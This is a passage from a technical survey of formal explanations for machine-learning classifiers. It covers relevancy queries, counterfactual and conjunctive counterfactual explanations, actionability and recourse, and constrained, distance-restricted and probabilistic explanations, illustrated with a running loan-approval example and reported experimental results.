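| Guess | Class with the rest at 0 / at 1 | Finding | Rule for later guesses |
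|---|---|---|---|
| {4} | 0 / 1 | no guarantee | include 1, 2 or 3 |
| {1, 4} | 0 / 1 | no guarantee | include 2 or 3 |
| {1, 2, 4} | 1 / 1 | 4 is superfluous | leave out 1 or 2 |
| {1, 3, 4} | 1 / 1 | 4 is superfluous | leave out 1 or 3 |
| {2, 3, 4} | 1 / 1 | 4 is superfluous | leave out 2 or 3 |
| {2, 4} | 0 / 1 | no guarantee | include 1 or 3 |
| {3, 4} | 0 / 1 | no guarantee | include 1 or 2 |

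The rules now require at least two of the features 1, 2 and 3 but allow at most one. No set satisfies them, so feature 4 is irrelevant. (The run that Huang and colleagues print stops after {2, 3, 4} because it adds the wrong rule for that set, but its conclusion is correct.)

For income, feature 1, the search can end after two guesses. The set {1} does not guarantee approval, but {1, 2} does, as long as income stays fixed. The algorithm can answer "yes" once it finds one such set, but to answer "no" it must rule out every set that contains the feature. In this example, reaching a "no" took seven guesses to rule out eight sets. On larger problems, each rule can exclude a huge number of sets, but in the worst case the number of guesses still grows exponentially.

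### Experiments from 2022 and 2023

Huang and colleagues tested this algorithm on deep lattice networks, a kind of neural network that can be built to be monotonic. They trained one network on each of five public datasets. For each network, they randomly chose 200 pairs of an instance and a feature and used the algorithm to decide whether the feature was relevant. Running the networks took at least 97 per cent of the time, and the SAT solver's share was negligible.

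They also tested a different method on sentential decision diagrams, a special kind of d-DNNF circuit. For these circuits, a single SAT formula can express whether a feature t is relevant. The formula contains two copies of the circuit, one to check that a set of features guarantees the class and another to check that the set no longer guarantees it without t. Average times were under 25 seconds for all 11 circuits, but the slowest query took almost 16 minutes.

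Random forests require more work because each check is itself a hard problem. In *Solving Explainability Queries with Quantification*, Huang, Izza and Marques-Silva (2023) adapted the guess-and-refine algorithm by using a solver for these checks too. The new version works for any classifier one can describe in logic. They tested it on forests of 100 trees trained on 18 datasets, with up to 200 queries per forest, and it answered every query within the 20-minute limit.

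| Classifier | Size | Average time per query | Queries with the answer "relevant" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentential decision diagrams (2022) | 183–513 features, 3,704–9,472 nodes | 0.5–22.7 s | 85–100% |
| Deep lattice networks (2022) | five small tabular datasets | 1.4–8.3 s | 35–74% |
| Random forests (2023) | 7–40 features, 1,426–10,176 nodes | 0.1–6.9 s for "yes", 0.1–62 s for "no" | 26–99% |

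For the forests, it can be much harder to establish that a feature is irrelevant than that it is relevant. On a chess dataset with 36 features, the algorithm needed an average of 285 guesses when the feature was relevant and 11,261 when it was not. Both numbers are very small compared with the 34 billion sets that contain a given feature.

An alternative to guess and refine is to write the whole question as a quantified Boolean formula, which can contain "there is" and "for every", and give it to a solver for such formulas. Huang, Izza and Marques-Silva tried two of these solvers. On small forests, guess and refine was usually at least ten times faster. On the large forests, most of the queries run on the two solvers timed out, and on the dataset with 40 features neither solved any.

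The high shares of relevant features support the earlier complaint that relevancy may not narrow down the list of features much. This evidence is weakest for the sentential decision diagrams, because Huang and colleagues generated the instances at random instead of taking them from real data. For random forests, the share ranges from 26 per cent on one thyroid dataset to 99 per cent on a dataset of handwritten digits.

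### Other ways to find relevant features

Because a feature is relevant exactly when it belongs to some CXp, a complete list of either AXps or CXps identifies all the relevant features. *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (2026) converts forests into circuits and uses them to list both kinds of explanation for up to 100 test instances per dataset. It reports that building the circuits scales very well with the number of trees. A complete list settles relevancy for every feature at once but may be exponentially long, whereas guess and refine can stop at the first suitable set.

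The problem becomes much easier if an explanation has to hold only for a given sample of inputs. In this setting, *Efficient and Rigorous Model-Agnostic Explanations*, from 2025, proves that all CXps, and therefore all relevant features, can be computed in polynomial time. However, a feature that is irrelevant on the sample may be relevant when all possible inputs are considered.

### ExplAIner, a language for asking about classifiers

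Arenas and colleagues propose a general query language for yes/no classifiers, ExplAIner, instead of a separate algorithm for each question. Variables in ExplAIner stand for partial inputs, in which some features have no value. A query can compare partial inputs, and it can also test whether every way of completing one leads to class 1, or to class 0.

The query for relevancy uses the removal test, which keeps it simple. A direct translation of the definition would check whether there is a set that guarantees the class while every smaller set fails to. That combines "there is" with "for every" in a way that can't generally be expressed in the language.

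This restriction limits how hard a query can be to answer. The earlier language FOIL has no such restriction, and Arenas and colleagues prove that some of its queries are hard for arbitrarily high levels of the polynomial hierarchy, even on decision trees. A fixed ExplAIner query needs only a fixed number of calls to a SAT solver, and the relevancy query needs just one. This guarantee covers decision trees, d-DNNF circuits and other classifiers for which checking all completions of a partial input takes polynomial time. It does not cover random forests or neural networks in general, and it does not limit how long each call takes.

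### The limits of current methods

The 2023 experiments on random forests still appear to be the largest on relevancy itself. *Trustable Explainable AI* (Marques-Silva, 2026) uses random forests as its main example of how SAT solvers can decide relevancy.

Deciding relevancy is still infeasible for large neural networks unless they have a special structure, such as monotonicity. Marques-Silva reports "no observable improvements" since 2019 in computing ordinary AXps for neural networks, and deciding relevancy is even harder. Researchers have therefore turned to explanations that need only hold within some distance of the instance.

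An auditor can still flip a yes/no feature such as gender and run the network again. If the class changes, the feature is both necessary and relevant. Otherwise, it may or may not be relevant.

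## Counterfactual explanations compared with contrastive ones

A counterfactual explanation describes what a decision would have been if one thing had been different, as when an auditor changes an applicant's gender and runs the network again. Many researchers use "counterfactual" and "contrastive" interchangeably, but *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (2024) and *Alterfactual Explanations* (2022) both object to this.

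In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller distinguishes a counterfactual, which is a hypothetical case in which a cause did not occur, from a foil, which is an outcome that did not occur. For the rejected loan applicant, "she has an income" is a counterfactual and "the bank approves her" is a foil. A contrastive question includes a foil, and giving a counterfactual is one way to answer the question.

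Counterfactual explanations have been defined in several ways, and how they compare with CXps depends on the definition. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) distinguishes five types by the axioms they satisfy. The comparison below uses three definitions: a nearby input with another class, a conditional about the closest possible worlds, and a set of changes with a guarantee.

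### A nearby input with another class

The point-based definition comes from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. They wanted people to receive reasons for automated decisions without needing to understand the system's inner workings. In their example, a lender refuses a loan to a person who earns £30,000 but would have offered it if the person earned £45,000. A counterfactual explanation gives new values for some variables and the score that would have resulted with all the others unchanged. Ideally, the new values are as close as possible to the old ones.

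To find such a point x′, a program minimizes

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where x is the person's data, f is the classifier's score, y′ is the desired score and d is a distance. The first term penalizes missing the desired score, and the second penalizes large changes. The program raises λ step by step until the score is close enough to y′. Software that can train the classifier can usually do this minimization too, so the method also works for large neural networks.

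The result depends heavily on the distance. Wachter and colleagues recommend adding up |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ over all features k, where MADₖ is the feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much it varies in the data. This distance lets widely varying features move further and tends to leave most features unchanged. (It needs adjusting for yes/no features, because their median absolute deviation is zero whenever more than half of the people have the same value.)

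They tested several distances on a network that predicts law students' first-year grades. For one student with an above-average prediction, they asked what changes would have made the prediction average. Under the Euclidean distance, the answer included an earlier grade average of −1.6, which is impossible. Under the recommended distance, the grade average stayed at 3.7 and the entrance exam score fell from 48.0 to 32.4.

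In the loan example, the simplest distance is the number of features that change. The only approved input at distance 1 from the rejected applicant (0, 1, 0, 0) is (1, 1, 0, 0), so gaining an income is the closest change. Gaining a guarantor and a clean record leads to (0, 1, 1, 1), at distance 2. The set {3, 4} is therefore a CXp but not a smallest one.

The nearest point depends on how much weight each change has in the distance. If gaining an income had weight 5 and every other change had weight 1, changing {3, 4} would give the nearest point. Suppose that changing a feature adds a fixed positive weight to the distance, whatever its new value. The features changed to reach a nearest point of another class then always form a CXp, since undoing an unnecessary change would shorten the distance. Conversely, every CXp gives a nearest point under some weights, namely when each feature outside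 it has more weight than all its own features together. A point-based method therefore has to choose one of the CXps by fixing the distance in advance. In practice, an optimizer may stop at a point with unnecessary changes, and the changed features are then only a weak CXp.

### The closest-world conditional

On the account developed by the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, a sentence such as "if she had an income, the bank would approve her" is true if, of the worlds where she has an income, the bank approves her in all those closest to the actual world. Liu and Lorini (2021), in *A Unified Logical Framework for Explanations in Classifier Systems*, adapt the idea to classifiers with yes/no features. The worlds are inputs, and the closest ones share the most feature values with the instance. Here are some conditionals about the rejected applicant.

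| If she had … | Closest inputs | Bank's decision | "… the bank would approve her" |
|---|---|---|---|
| an income | (1, 1, 0, 0) | approve | true |
| a guarantor and a clean record | (0, 1, 1, 1) | approve | true |
| an income and a guarantor | (1, 1, 1, 0) | approve | true |
| a clean record | (0, 1, 0, 1) | reject | false |
| an income but no savings | (1, 0, 0, 0) | reject | false |
| an income or a clean record | (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1) | approve the first, reject the second | false |

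The second conditional is true because (0, 1, 1, 1) is approved and is the closest input in which she has both a guarantor and a clean record. It does not have to be the closest approved input, and here it is not. Liu and Lorini prove that every CXp makes its own conditional true in this way.

The converse is false, as the third row shows. The conditional about an income and a guarantor is true, but {1, 3} is not a CXp because the guarantor is unnecessary. The two notions coincide for a single feature. Liu and Lorini conclude that a CXp is a counterfactual explanation in which every change is needed.

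Their result relies on yes/no features, each of which can change in only one way. The grade average and essay of the university applicant from earlier formed a CXp. But the conditional "if her average and essay had been different, the university would have admitted her" is false, because one of the closest inputs that fit the condition has a lower average and a good essay, and that input still leads to a rejection.

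The logic expresses all these notions with one kind of operator. For a set X of features, [X]φ means that φ is true of every input with the instance's values on X, and ⟨X⟩φ means that φ is true of at least one such input. So X is a weak AXp if [X](the class is c) holds, and Y is a weak CXp if ⟨the features outside Y⟩(the class is not c) holds. For the conditional, the first step is to find the largest number k of features that can keep their values while the "if" part is true. The second is to check that the "then" part is true whenever the "if" part is true and any k features keep their values. For "a guarantor and a clean record", k is 2, and only income and savings can keep their values.

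Liu and Lorini do not give an algorithm for finding these explanations, but Ignatiev and colleagues gave one in 2026. It collects all the closest inputs that have a different class and joins them with "or". For the rejected applicant, the result is "she has an income". For someone who has an income and nothing else, it is "savings or a clean record", because either would get that person the loan.

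To compute a closest-world explanation, a program has to list all the smallest CXps and all their witnesses. There can be exponentially many witnesses, or infinitely many if features are numerical. The further problem of finding the shortest equivalent formula is Σ₂ᵖ-hard. The explanation can also leave out useful information. It would not tell the rejected applicant that a guarantor and a clean record would get her the loan.

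### Changed features, witness and support

The 2026 paper by Ignatiev and colleagues therefore introduces the conjunctive counterfactual explanation, or CFXp. It has three parts:

- a set Y of changed features;
- a witness w, which is an input that agrees with the instance v outside Y and has another class;
- a support S, which is a set of features outside Y that have to keep their old values.

Together they must satisfy

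∀x ∈ 𝔽. (∀i ∈ Y. xᵢ = wᵢ) ∧ (∀i ∈ S. xᵢ = vᵢ) → κ(x) ≠ c.

This means that if the features in Y take their new values and those in S keep their old ones, the class is no longer c, whatever values the remaining features take. A targeted version replaces κ(x) ≠ c with κ(x) = q for a chosen class q. A set Y is a weak CFXp if suitable w and S exist, and a CFXp if, in addition, no proper subset of Y is a weak CFXp.

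The rejected applicant has two CFXps, shown here with the smallest support for each.

| Changed features | Witness | Support | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | (1, 1, 0, 0) | {2} | With an income, she gets the loan as long as she keeps her savings. |
| {3, 4} | (0, 1, 1, 1) | ∅ | With a guarantor and a clean record, she gets the loan whatever happens to her income and savings. |

Savings appear in the first support, although they are irrelevant to the rejection, because the support is for the approval she would get, and one of the bank's grounds for approval is income and savings together. An adviser who told her only that savings played no part in the rejection could mislead her into spending them.

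The second change involves more features but has the stronger guarantee, so someone who expects her circumstances to shift might prefer it. Counting the changed features would not reveal this advantage.

### Where the support comes from

Ignatiev and colleagues prove that the sets of changed features in CFXps are exactly the CXps. One direction holds because the witness satisfies the conditions of its own CFXp and so must have another class. The other direction starts with any weak CXp and its witness, and puts all the unchanged features into the support. Only the witness then meets the conditions, so the guarantee holds trivially.

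The new definition therefore adds the new values and the support, but no information about which features to change. Its usefulness depends on keeping the support small, because if the support contains every unchanged feature, the explanation covers only one point, as it does in a point-based method.

An AXp of the witness provides a support with no superfluous features. For the rejected applicant who gains an income, the witness is (1, 1, 0, 0), and the only AXp for its approval is {1, 2}. Removing the changed feature 1 leaves the support {2}.

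This works because every AXp of the witness contains all the features in the CXp. Suppose some set X guaranteed the witness's class but left out a changed feature. We could start from the original instance and make only the changes to features in X. The resulting input would agree with the witness on all of X, so it would have the witness's class. But it would need fewer changes than the CXp, which is impossible because the CXp is minimal.

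Ignatiev and colleagues state only that some AXp of the witness contains the CXp, but their proof establishes it for all of them. In the terms used earlier, every changed feature is necessary for the new decision. (One of their propositions also rules out an AXp of the witness that equals the CXp. That is a slip, since {3, 4} is both in the loan example, and their own example contains a similar case.)

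A witness may have several AXps and therefore several possible supports. An applicant with savings and a clean record, (0, 1, 0, 1), can get the loan by gaining an income. The support can be {2} or {4}, since an income and either one of these features are enough. A single CFXp includes only one of these supports, so she may conclude that she must keep her savings when an income and a clean record would be enough.

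The algorithm combines two familiar procedures:

1. It finds a CXp and a witness by restoring features one at a time, as for targeted CXps.
2. It runs the deletion algorithm on the witness, but tests only the features outside the CXp, because the AXp has to contain the others. The tested features that remain are the support.

If the first step restores the loan features in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, it returns {3, 4}, while the reverse order returns {1}. The algorithm does not use a distance measure, so it may miss the closest change, but it needs only a linear number of solver calls.

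### Experiments on trees and networks

Ignatiev and colleagues tested the method on 21 public datasets with 7 to 60 features. They explained 3,755 predictions, at most 200 per dataset, for boosted trees and neural networks. The boosted trees had 50 trees per class with a depth of 3 or 4. The neural networks had two hidden layers of 16 and 8 ReLU neurons, which pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise, and at most 1,121 trained parameters. They used a MaxSAT solver for the trees, which looks for an assignment that satisfies clauses of the greatest total weight, and a MILP solver for the networks. The time limit was five minutes per explanation.

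| Mean (median) per prediction | Boosted trees | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Features in an AXp of the prediction | 9.0 (8) | 19.7 (15) |
| Changed features in a CFXp | 2.0 (1) | 2.1 (1) |
| Features in its support | 8.2 (7) | 20.6 (17) |
| Seconds for an AXp | 1.53 (0.27) | 0.24 (0.08) |
| Seconds for a CXp | 0.78 (0.18) | 0.06 (0.03) |
| Seconds for a CFXp | 2.10 (0.50) | 0.31 (0.08) |
| Seconds for a closest-world explanation | at least 51.9 (2.17) | not run |

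The solvers found a CFXp for every prediction. Listing the closest worlds reached the time limit in 428 cases (11 per cent), and the mean time of 51.9 seconds counts each of these as 300 seconds. The 3,327 completed lists contained between 1 and 17,697 worlds, with a mean of 118 and a median of 19. For the networks, such a list could be infinite, because their inputs are continuous and no thresholds divide them into finitely many intervals, as thresholds do in trees.

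A typical CFXp changes one feature, but its guarantee depends on many others. For the trees, an average of 58.3 per cent of the features were free, meaning they were in neither the changed set nor the support. This figure is somewhat inflated because some trees leave many of the features in the data unused. In one dataset, the trees use only one of the 58 features. Among the features that the trees use, 48.9 per cent were free.

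The guarantee was much weaker for the networks. Only 17.4 per cent of the features were free, and 21.8 per cent of the CFXps covered only the witness. This was partly because the solver often picked a witness that barely crossed the boundary between classes. Choosing a witness further inside the new class, with the same changed features, raised the share of free features to 22.2 per cent and cut the share of CFXps that covered only the witness to 11.8 per cent. This took an extra 4 milliseconds on average.

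Ignatiev and colleagues also compared CFXps with three point-based methods. DiCE, as they configured it, draws random candidates and then tries to undo some of the changes. Growing Spheres samples points in ever wider rings around the instance. The third was an implementation of Wachter and colleagues' optimization method. Ignatiev and colleagues ran each returned point through the classifier to confirm that its class differed from the instance's.

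| Classifier | Method | Confirmed points (of 3,755) | Mean features changed | Mean changed by CFXps in the same cases | CFXp changed no more features | Mean seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees | DiCE | 3,754 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 87.2% | 0.5 |
| Trees | Growing Spheres | 3,755 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 95.3% | 5.5 |
| Trees | Wachter and colleagues | 3,461 | 20.6 | 2.0 | 100% | 41.1 |
| Networks | DiCE | 3,755 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 79.9% | 0.4 |
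| Networks | Growing Spheres | 3,692 | 9.8 | 1.9 | 97.2% | 27.6 |
| Networks | Wachter and colleagues | 3,357 | 20.1 | 2.0 | 99.7% | 4.2 |

The comparison with the third method is uneven because that method minimizes the total size of the changes rather than their number. DiCE is the strongest competitor to the CFXp method. It was about four times as fast on trees, and on networks it changed almost the same number of features on average.

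DiCE also found smaller changes in a fifth of the network cases. This can happen because a CFXp is subset-minimal but not necessarily smallest. On the promoters dataset of DNA sequences, DiCE changed fewer features in 81 per cent of the network cases, averaging 4.2 against 6.1. If small changes are the main goal, the method would need to search for a smallest CXp, which these experiments did only as part of listing the closest worlds.

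One could also take a point from DiCE and compute an AXp for it. In the experiments, this left about as many features free as a CFXp did, but the AXp omitted at least one of the changed features for 22.6 per cent of the DiCE points on trees and 9.2 per cent on networks. Ignatiev and colleagues regard these omissions as a practical drawback. They are also a useful warning, because any changed feature that the AXp omits could have kept its old value without affecting the new class.

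### Features that cannot change

Ignatiev and colleagues call CFXps actionable, a word usually reserved for changes that a person could make. But their definition doesn't distinguish between features a person can change, such as her bank balance, and those she can't, such as her age. The experiments also did not test whether anyone could carry out the changes.

Wachter and colleagues admit that a single counterfactual may depend on facts the person can't change, even when other changes would work. In the study of law students, the explanation for one Black student was that the predicted grade would have been average if the exam score had been 33.5 and the student had been white. They suggest offering several different counterfactuals. A list of CXps also gives the person several options. If the rejected loan applicant cares for a relative and can't take a job, she can still look for a guarantor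 and repair her credit record.

Other researchers restrict the search itself. *ElliCE* (2026) keeps immutable features such as age fixed and limits others to a permitted range or direction, so that a person's level of education, for example, can't fall. *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions* (2026) defines a feasible counterfactual as one that respects such limits and any known causal constraints. It uses "recourse" only for feasible counterfactuals that make few, small changes.

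A restricted search for counterfactuals may find none. *From Explaining to Enabling* (2026), a study of insurance pricing, adapts the WhatIf method, which looks for a suitable customer in the training data. The adapted version accepts only customers with the same immutable categories, such as sex, and similar values for immutable numeric features. If there are none, it uses customers who share as many of the immutable categories as possible, so its suggestion may involve a change that the person can't make.

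A solver can determine whether any permitted change would alter the decision. By the complement rule, the applicant can get another decision without changing her immutable features exactly when those features alone do not guarantee the current one. If only her income is immutable, she can still get another decision by changing {3, 4}. If she can't get a guarantor either, her immutable features {1, 3} form an AXp for the rejection, and changing her savings or credit record won't help. This test covers all possible inputs, whereas failing to find a similar customer in the data proves very little. But it relies on the list of immutable features being correct.

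### Linked and costly changes

Features can also affect one another. Suppose the rejected applicant finds a job but has to spend her savings on moving to another city. She becomes (1, 0, 0, 0), and the bank still rejects her. She could have learned from the support {2} that her savings mattered, but not that taking the job would use them up. If the steady pay later helps her clean up her credit record, she becomes (1, 0, 0, 1), and the bank approves her. Predicting either outcome requires knowing how her features depend on one another, and the bank's classifier doesn't contain that information.

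*Causal Machine Learning* (2022) uses this point to separate counterfactual explanations from algorithmic recourse. Counterfactual explanations look for the nearest input with the desired class, while recourse looks for the set of actions that requires the least effort, taking their side effects into account. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) describes the usual way to compute these effects. It uses a causal model, which has a function for each feature that computes it from its causes. The first step is to infer which background factors would produce the person's present features. The features she acts on are then set to their new values, and the rest are recomputed. The paper argues that without such a model, counterfactual explanations are mainly useful for auditing or debugging a classifier.

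Wachter and colleagues knew that their method treated features as independent. They defended this by arguing that accurate causal models are very difficult to build and to explain to the public, and that one important use of counterfactuals is to help people find mistakes in their data, which can reasonably be treated as independent of one another. The second argument is convincing for that use, since if the bank has overlooked the applicant's income, correcting her file will not reduce her savings. It gives less support to their other aim of telling people how to get a better decision in future, because a real change to one feature can affect others.

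Changing the fewest features may not take the least effort. For some applicants, finding a guarantor and paying an old bill would be easier than finding a job. A program could give each feature a weight for how hard it is to change and look for the CXp with the lowest total, but the weights differ from person to person. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* therefore proposes asking people for their own constraints. Even then, adding up the weights can overstate the effort, because a guarantor who pays the old bill would change two features with one action.

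### Who decides what counts as actionable

*Counterfactual Training* (2026) changes the classifier instead of the explanation. It trains the classifier to be less sensitive to features that the classifier's owner must mark as immutable, so that counterfactuals rely more on the others. The paper acknowledges several risks. Other features may serve as proxies for the immutable ones, and an owner could misuse the method to favour explanations based on features that some groups find harder to change. The paper also describes deciding what counts as actionable as a major open challenge.

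Leaving out changes that a person can't make may also hide discrimination. In Liu and Lorini's example, Alice is a woman who has a job and rents a flat. The lender accepts only applicants who have a job and either are male or own property, so it rejects her. Her CXps are gender and property ownership. Liu and Lorini note that ownership is more actionable, but that she could also accuse the lender of bias. If the lender reported only the changes she could make, it would advise her to buy property without telling her that a man in her position would get the loan.

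## Explanations that need to hold only for some inputs

A weak AXp has to guarantee the class for every combination of feature values, including combinations that no applicant could have and ones very unlike the applicant's own. Four common ways to relax this requirement are to leave out impossible inputs, consider only inputs near the instance, accept a high probability instead of a guarantee, or check the explanation against a sample.

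Leaving out impossible inputs, staying near the instance and using a sample all replace the feature space 𝔽 with a smaller set S. A set X of features is then a weak AXp if

∀x ∈ S. (∀i ∈ X. xᵢ = vᵢ) → κ(x) = c,

and a set Y is a weak CXp if some input in S agrees with v outside Y and has another class. The earlier proofs of monotonicity, the complement rule and the hitting-set duality never use the fact that 𝔽 contains every combination of values, so they work for any S. A feature still belongs to some AXp exactly when it belongs to some CXp, and the removal test for relevancy still works.

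However, the explanations themselves can change. Shrinking S can only remove counterexamples, so every weak AXp remains a weak AXp, and new ones may appear. If every input in S has class c, the empty set is a weak AXp, so no feature is relevant.

### Impossible inputs

Features often constrain one another. Only women can be pregnant, for example, so some combinations of sex and pregnancy never occur. Cooper and Amgoud (2023), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers Under Constraints*, start from a definition in earlier work that ignores such combinations. If C(x) means that x satisfies all the constraints, X is a weak AXp under constraints when

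∀x ∈ 𝔽. C(x) ∧ (∀i ∈ X. xᵢ = vᵢ) → κ(x) = c.

An example with two yes/no features shows that this definition can have odd results. The classifier returns 1 exactly when feature 1 is 0, and it ignores feature 2.

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | impossible |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Without the constraint, the only AXp for the input (0, 0) is {1}. With it, {2} is also an AXp, because (0, 0) is the only possible input in which feature 2 is 0. Cooper and Amgoud call {2} superfluous. It is logically correct, but only because feature 1 must be 0 whenever feature 2 is 0.

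Duality still holds in this example. The only possible input of class 0 is (1, 1), which differs from (0, 0) on both features. The only CXp is therefore {1, 2}, and its minimal hitting sets are {1} and {2}. But a relevant feature is no longer necessarily useful, since feature 2 is relevant but can't change any class by itself.

The same thing can happen to the rejected loan applicant, (0, 1, 0, 0). Suppose her savings are in a state scheme open only to people without an income, and the bank counts no other savings. Then no applicant can have both an income and counted savings, which leaves 12 possible applicants. The bank approves four of them, all with a clean record. The rejected applicant now has three AXps.

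| AXp under the constraint | Possible applicants who match it |
|---|---|
| {4} no clean record | 6 |
| {1, 3} no income, no guarantor | 4 |
| {2, 3} savings, no guarantor | 2 |

Savings are now relevant because they imply that she has no income. Income is no longer necessary, since {4} is enough for a rejection. Her CXps are {3, 4} and {1, 2, 4}. To gain an income, she would now have to give up her savings, and she would then need a clean record too.

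An explanation can also be redundant, meaning that it follows from a more general one. In Cooper and Amgoud's example, a classifier returns 1 for anyone who is female or pregnant. For a pregnant woman, "she is pregnant" and "she is female" are both AXps, but the first is redundant because the second already covers everyone who is pregnant.

The number of such explanations can be very large. Suppose a bank looks only at a "priority" mark, which an applicant has exactly when they have at least ten of 20 other items. For an applicant with all 20 items, the priority mark alone is an AXp, but so is each of the 184,756 sets of ten items, even though the bank never looks at those items.

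Cooper and Amgoud address this by comparing explanations by coverage, the set of possible inputs that match them. A weak AXp under constraints is a coverage-based explanation if no other such weak AXp covers all the same inputs and more. For the loan applicant, this removes {2, 3}, because everyone it covers also matches {1, 3}. In the priority example, only the mark itself remains. Two further versions remove unnecessary features and keep only one of several explanations with the same coverage.

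Coverage-based explanations lack some properties of AXps. The set {4} is a coverage-based explanation, but {1, 4} is not, because it covers fewer people, so monotonicity fails. Duality also fails. The applicant's minimal coverage-based explanations are {4} and {1, 3}, whose minimal hitting sets are {3, 4} and {1, 4}. But {1, 4} is not a weak CXp, since she can't gain an income while keeping her savings. However, savings are irrelevant again if relevancy is defined by the minimal coverage-based explanations.

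Requiring explanations to be coverage-based also makes them harder to compute. Checking a weak AXp is co-NP-complete, but checking whether it is coverage-based is complete for Π₂ᵖ, the class of complements of Σ₂ᵖ problems. For every candidate explanation that covers all the inputs the original covers and at least one more, there must be an input that is a counterexample to the candidate. To find a coverage-based explanation, Cooper and Amgoud start with any weak AXp and repeatedly replace it with one that has larger coverage until none exists. This takes at most as many rounds as there are features, but each round requires solving a problem at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

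### Nearby inputs

Neural networks that classify images have feature spaces that consist almost entirely of meaningless noise. A guarantee that covers all of it is expensive to compute and may not be worth much. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, therefore consider only inputs within a chosen distance ε of the instance. A set X is a distance-restricted weak AXp if

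∀x ∈ 𝔽. (∀i ∈ X. xᵢ = vᵢ) ∧ ‖x − v‖ ≤ ε → κ(x) = c.

The distance ‖x − v‖ can be the number of changed features, the sum of the changes, the Euclidean distance or the largest change to any one feature.

Suppose at most one of the rejected applicant's features may change. The only approved applicant this allows is (1, 1, 0, 0), so {1} is the only CXp and the only AXp. Income remains necessary, but the guarantor and the clean record become irrelevant, because they help the applicant only if she gains both. If two features may change, (0, 1, 1, 1) is also allowed, and her explanations are the same as without a limit.

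When only one feature may change, a feature is relevant exactly when it is necessary. Every CXp then consists of a single feature, and the only AXp contains exactly the necessary features. For an applicant with all four items, this AXp is empty, because she would still get the loan after losing any single item. *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* points out that an empty AXp means the classifier is robust at that instance, since no input within the chosen distance has another class.

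If the distance is the number of changed features, increasing ε can make features relevant but never irrelevant, since the CXps are the ordinary ones with at most ε features. This need not hold for other distances. Huang and Marques-Silva give an example with two features between 0 and 1 and the instance (1, 1) of class 1. Suppose that the class is 0 at (0.5, 0.5), (0, 1) and (1, 0) and 1 everywhere else, and that the distance is the largest change to either feature. For ε = 0.5, the only CXp is {1, 2}, so the AXps are {1} and {2}. For ε = 1, the CXps are {1} and {2}, so the only AXp is {1, 2}. Huang and Marques-Silva write that the number of AXps can't fall as ε grows, but here it falls from two to one. If (1, 0) had class 1 instead, feature 2 would be relevant for ε = 0.5 and irrelevant for ε = 1.

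The main advantage of a distance limit is that existing software can do the checking. Many tools search for adversarial examples to test how robust a neural network is. A set X of features is a distance-restricted weak AXp exactly when no adversarial example exists with those features fixed, so the deletion algorithm needs one query to a robustness tool per feature. The tool must support fixing features, report only real adversarial examples, and find one whenever one exists. If a query times out, the algorithm can keep that feature, and the result is still a weak AXp, though perhaps not a minimal one.

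Huang and Marques-Silva tested this on 45 networks from an aircraft collision avoidance system, each with 300 ReLU neurons. Earlier methods had handled only a few tens. With a limit of 80 minutes per query, Huang and Marques-Silva computed explanations for ε = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, and the larger value took longer. These networks have only five input features, so an explanation needs five queries. For images, which have hundreds of features, the number of queries becomes the bottleneck.

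*Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* reduces this bottleneck for CXps. Its baseline uses binary search, which can discard many pixels after one query. Its faster algorithm runs up to 30 queries at once. The table gives results for networks that classify traffic signs or handwritten digits. Dense networks connect each neuron to the whole previous layer, and convolutional networks scan an image in small patches.

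| Network | Largest change allowed per feature | Features in a CXp (mean) | Parallel search, mean seconds | Binary search, runs over the 4-hour limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, dense | 0.15 | 216 | 68 | 100% |
| Traffic signs, small convolutional | 0.008 | 130 | 18 | 100% |
| Digits, dense | 0.08 | 186 | 588 | 20% |
| Digits, small dense | 0.08 | 66 | 91 | 35% |
| Digits, convolutional | 0.15 | 572 | 933 | 100% |

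The parallel search found an explanation in every test. When the binary search finished, it was about as fast as the parallel search, averaging 611 and 75 seconds on the two dense digit networks. The parallel search had 60 processor cores, compared with two for the binary search.

These CXps are very long. One for the convolutional digit network contains 73 per cent of the 784 pixels. Because the distance limit allows only slight changes, hundreds of pixels must change together before the network changes its answer. Without a limit, many CXps for the boosted trees in the 2020 digit experiment consisted of one pixel. A long CXp is evidence of robustness to small changes, but it is a poor explanation of why the classifier did not choose another class.

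Duality still holds, so each CXp also proves that all its features are relevant within the chosen distance. The same study listed up to 100 CXps per image for two of the networks. A pixel missing from such a partial list may still be relevant.

A distance-restricted AXp guarantees nothing about inputs farther than ε from the instance being explained, and no value of ε is right for every purpose. A value that is too small makes the explanation empty, and one that is too large makes the queries too slow. Some papers no longer mention the restriction in the name, which can mislead readers. *FAME* (2026), for example, uses "abductive explanation" and "distance-restricted explanation" as synonyms.

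### High probability instead of a guarantee

Probabilistic explanations are meant to be shorter than AXps. A set X is a weak probabilistic AXp if, among all inputs that agree with v on X, the share with class c is at least a threshold T:

Pr(κ(x) = c | xᵢ = vᵢ for all i ∈ X) ≥ T.

The usual definition treats all inputs as equally likely. With T = 1, it gives the ordinary weak AXps.

For lower thresholds, monotonicity fails. The bank rejects 8 of the 16 possible applicants, so with nothing fixed, the probability of rejection is 1/2. Among the eight applicants with savings, it rejects only three, so fixing the rejected applicant's savings lowers the probability to 3/8. With T = 1/2, the empty set is therefore a weak probabilistic AXp, but {2} is not. Fixing another feature can lower the probability of rejection because some of the applicant's features favour approval.

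Duality also fails. With T = 1/2, {2} is the only one of the 16 feature sets that does not reach the threshold. If the complement rule defined the CXps, {1, 3, 4} would be the only CXp, and its minimal hitting sets would be {1}, {3} and {4}. Under duality, these would be the subset-minimal explanations, but the only subset-minimal explanation is the empty set.

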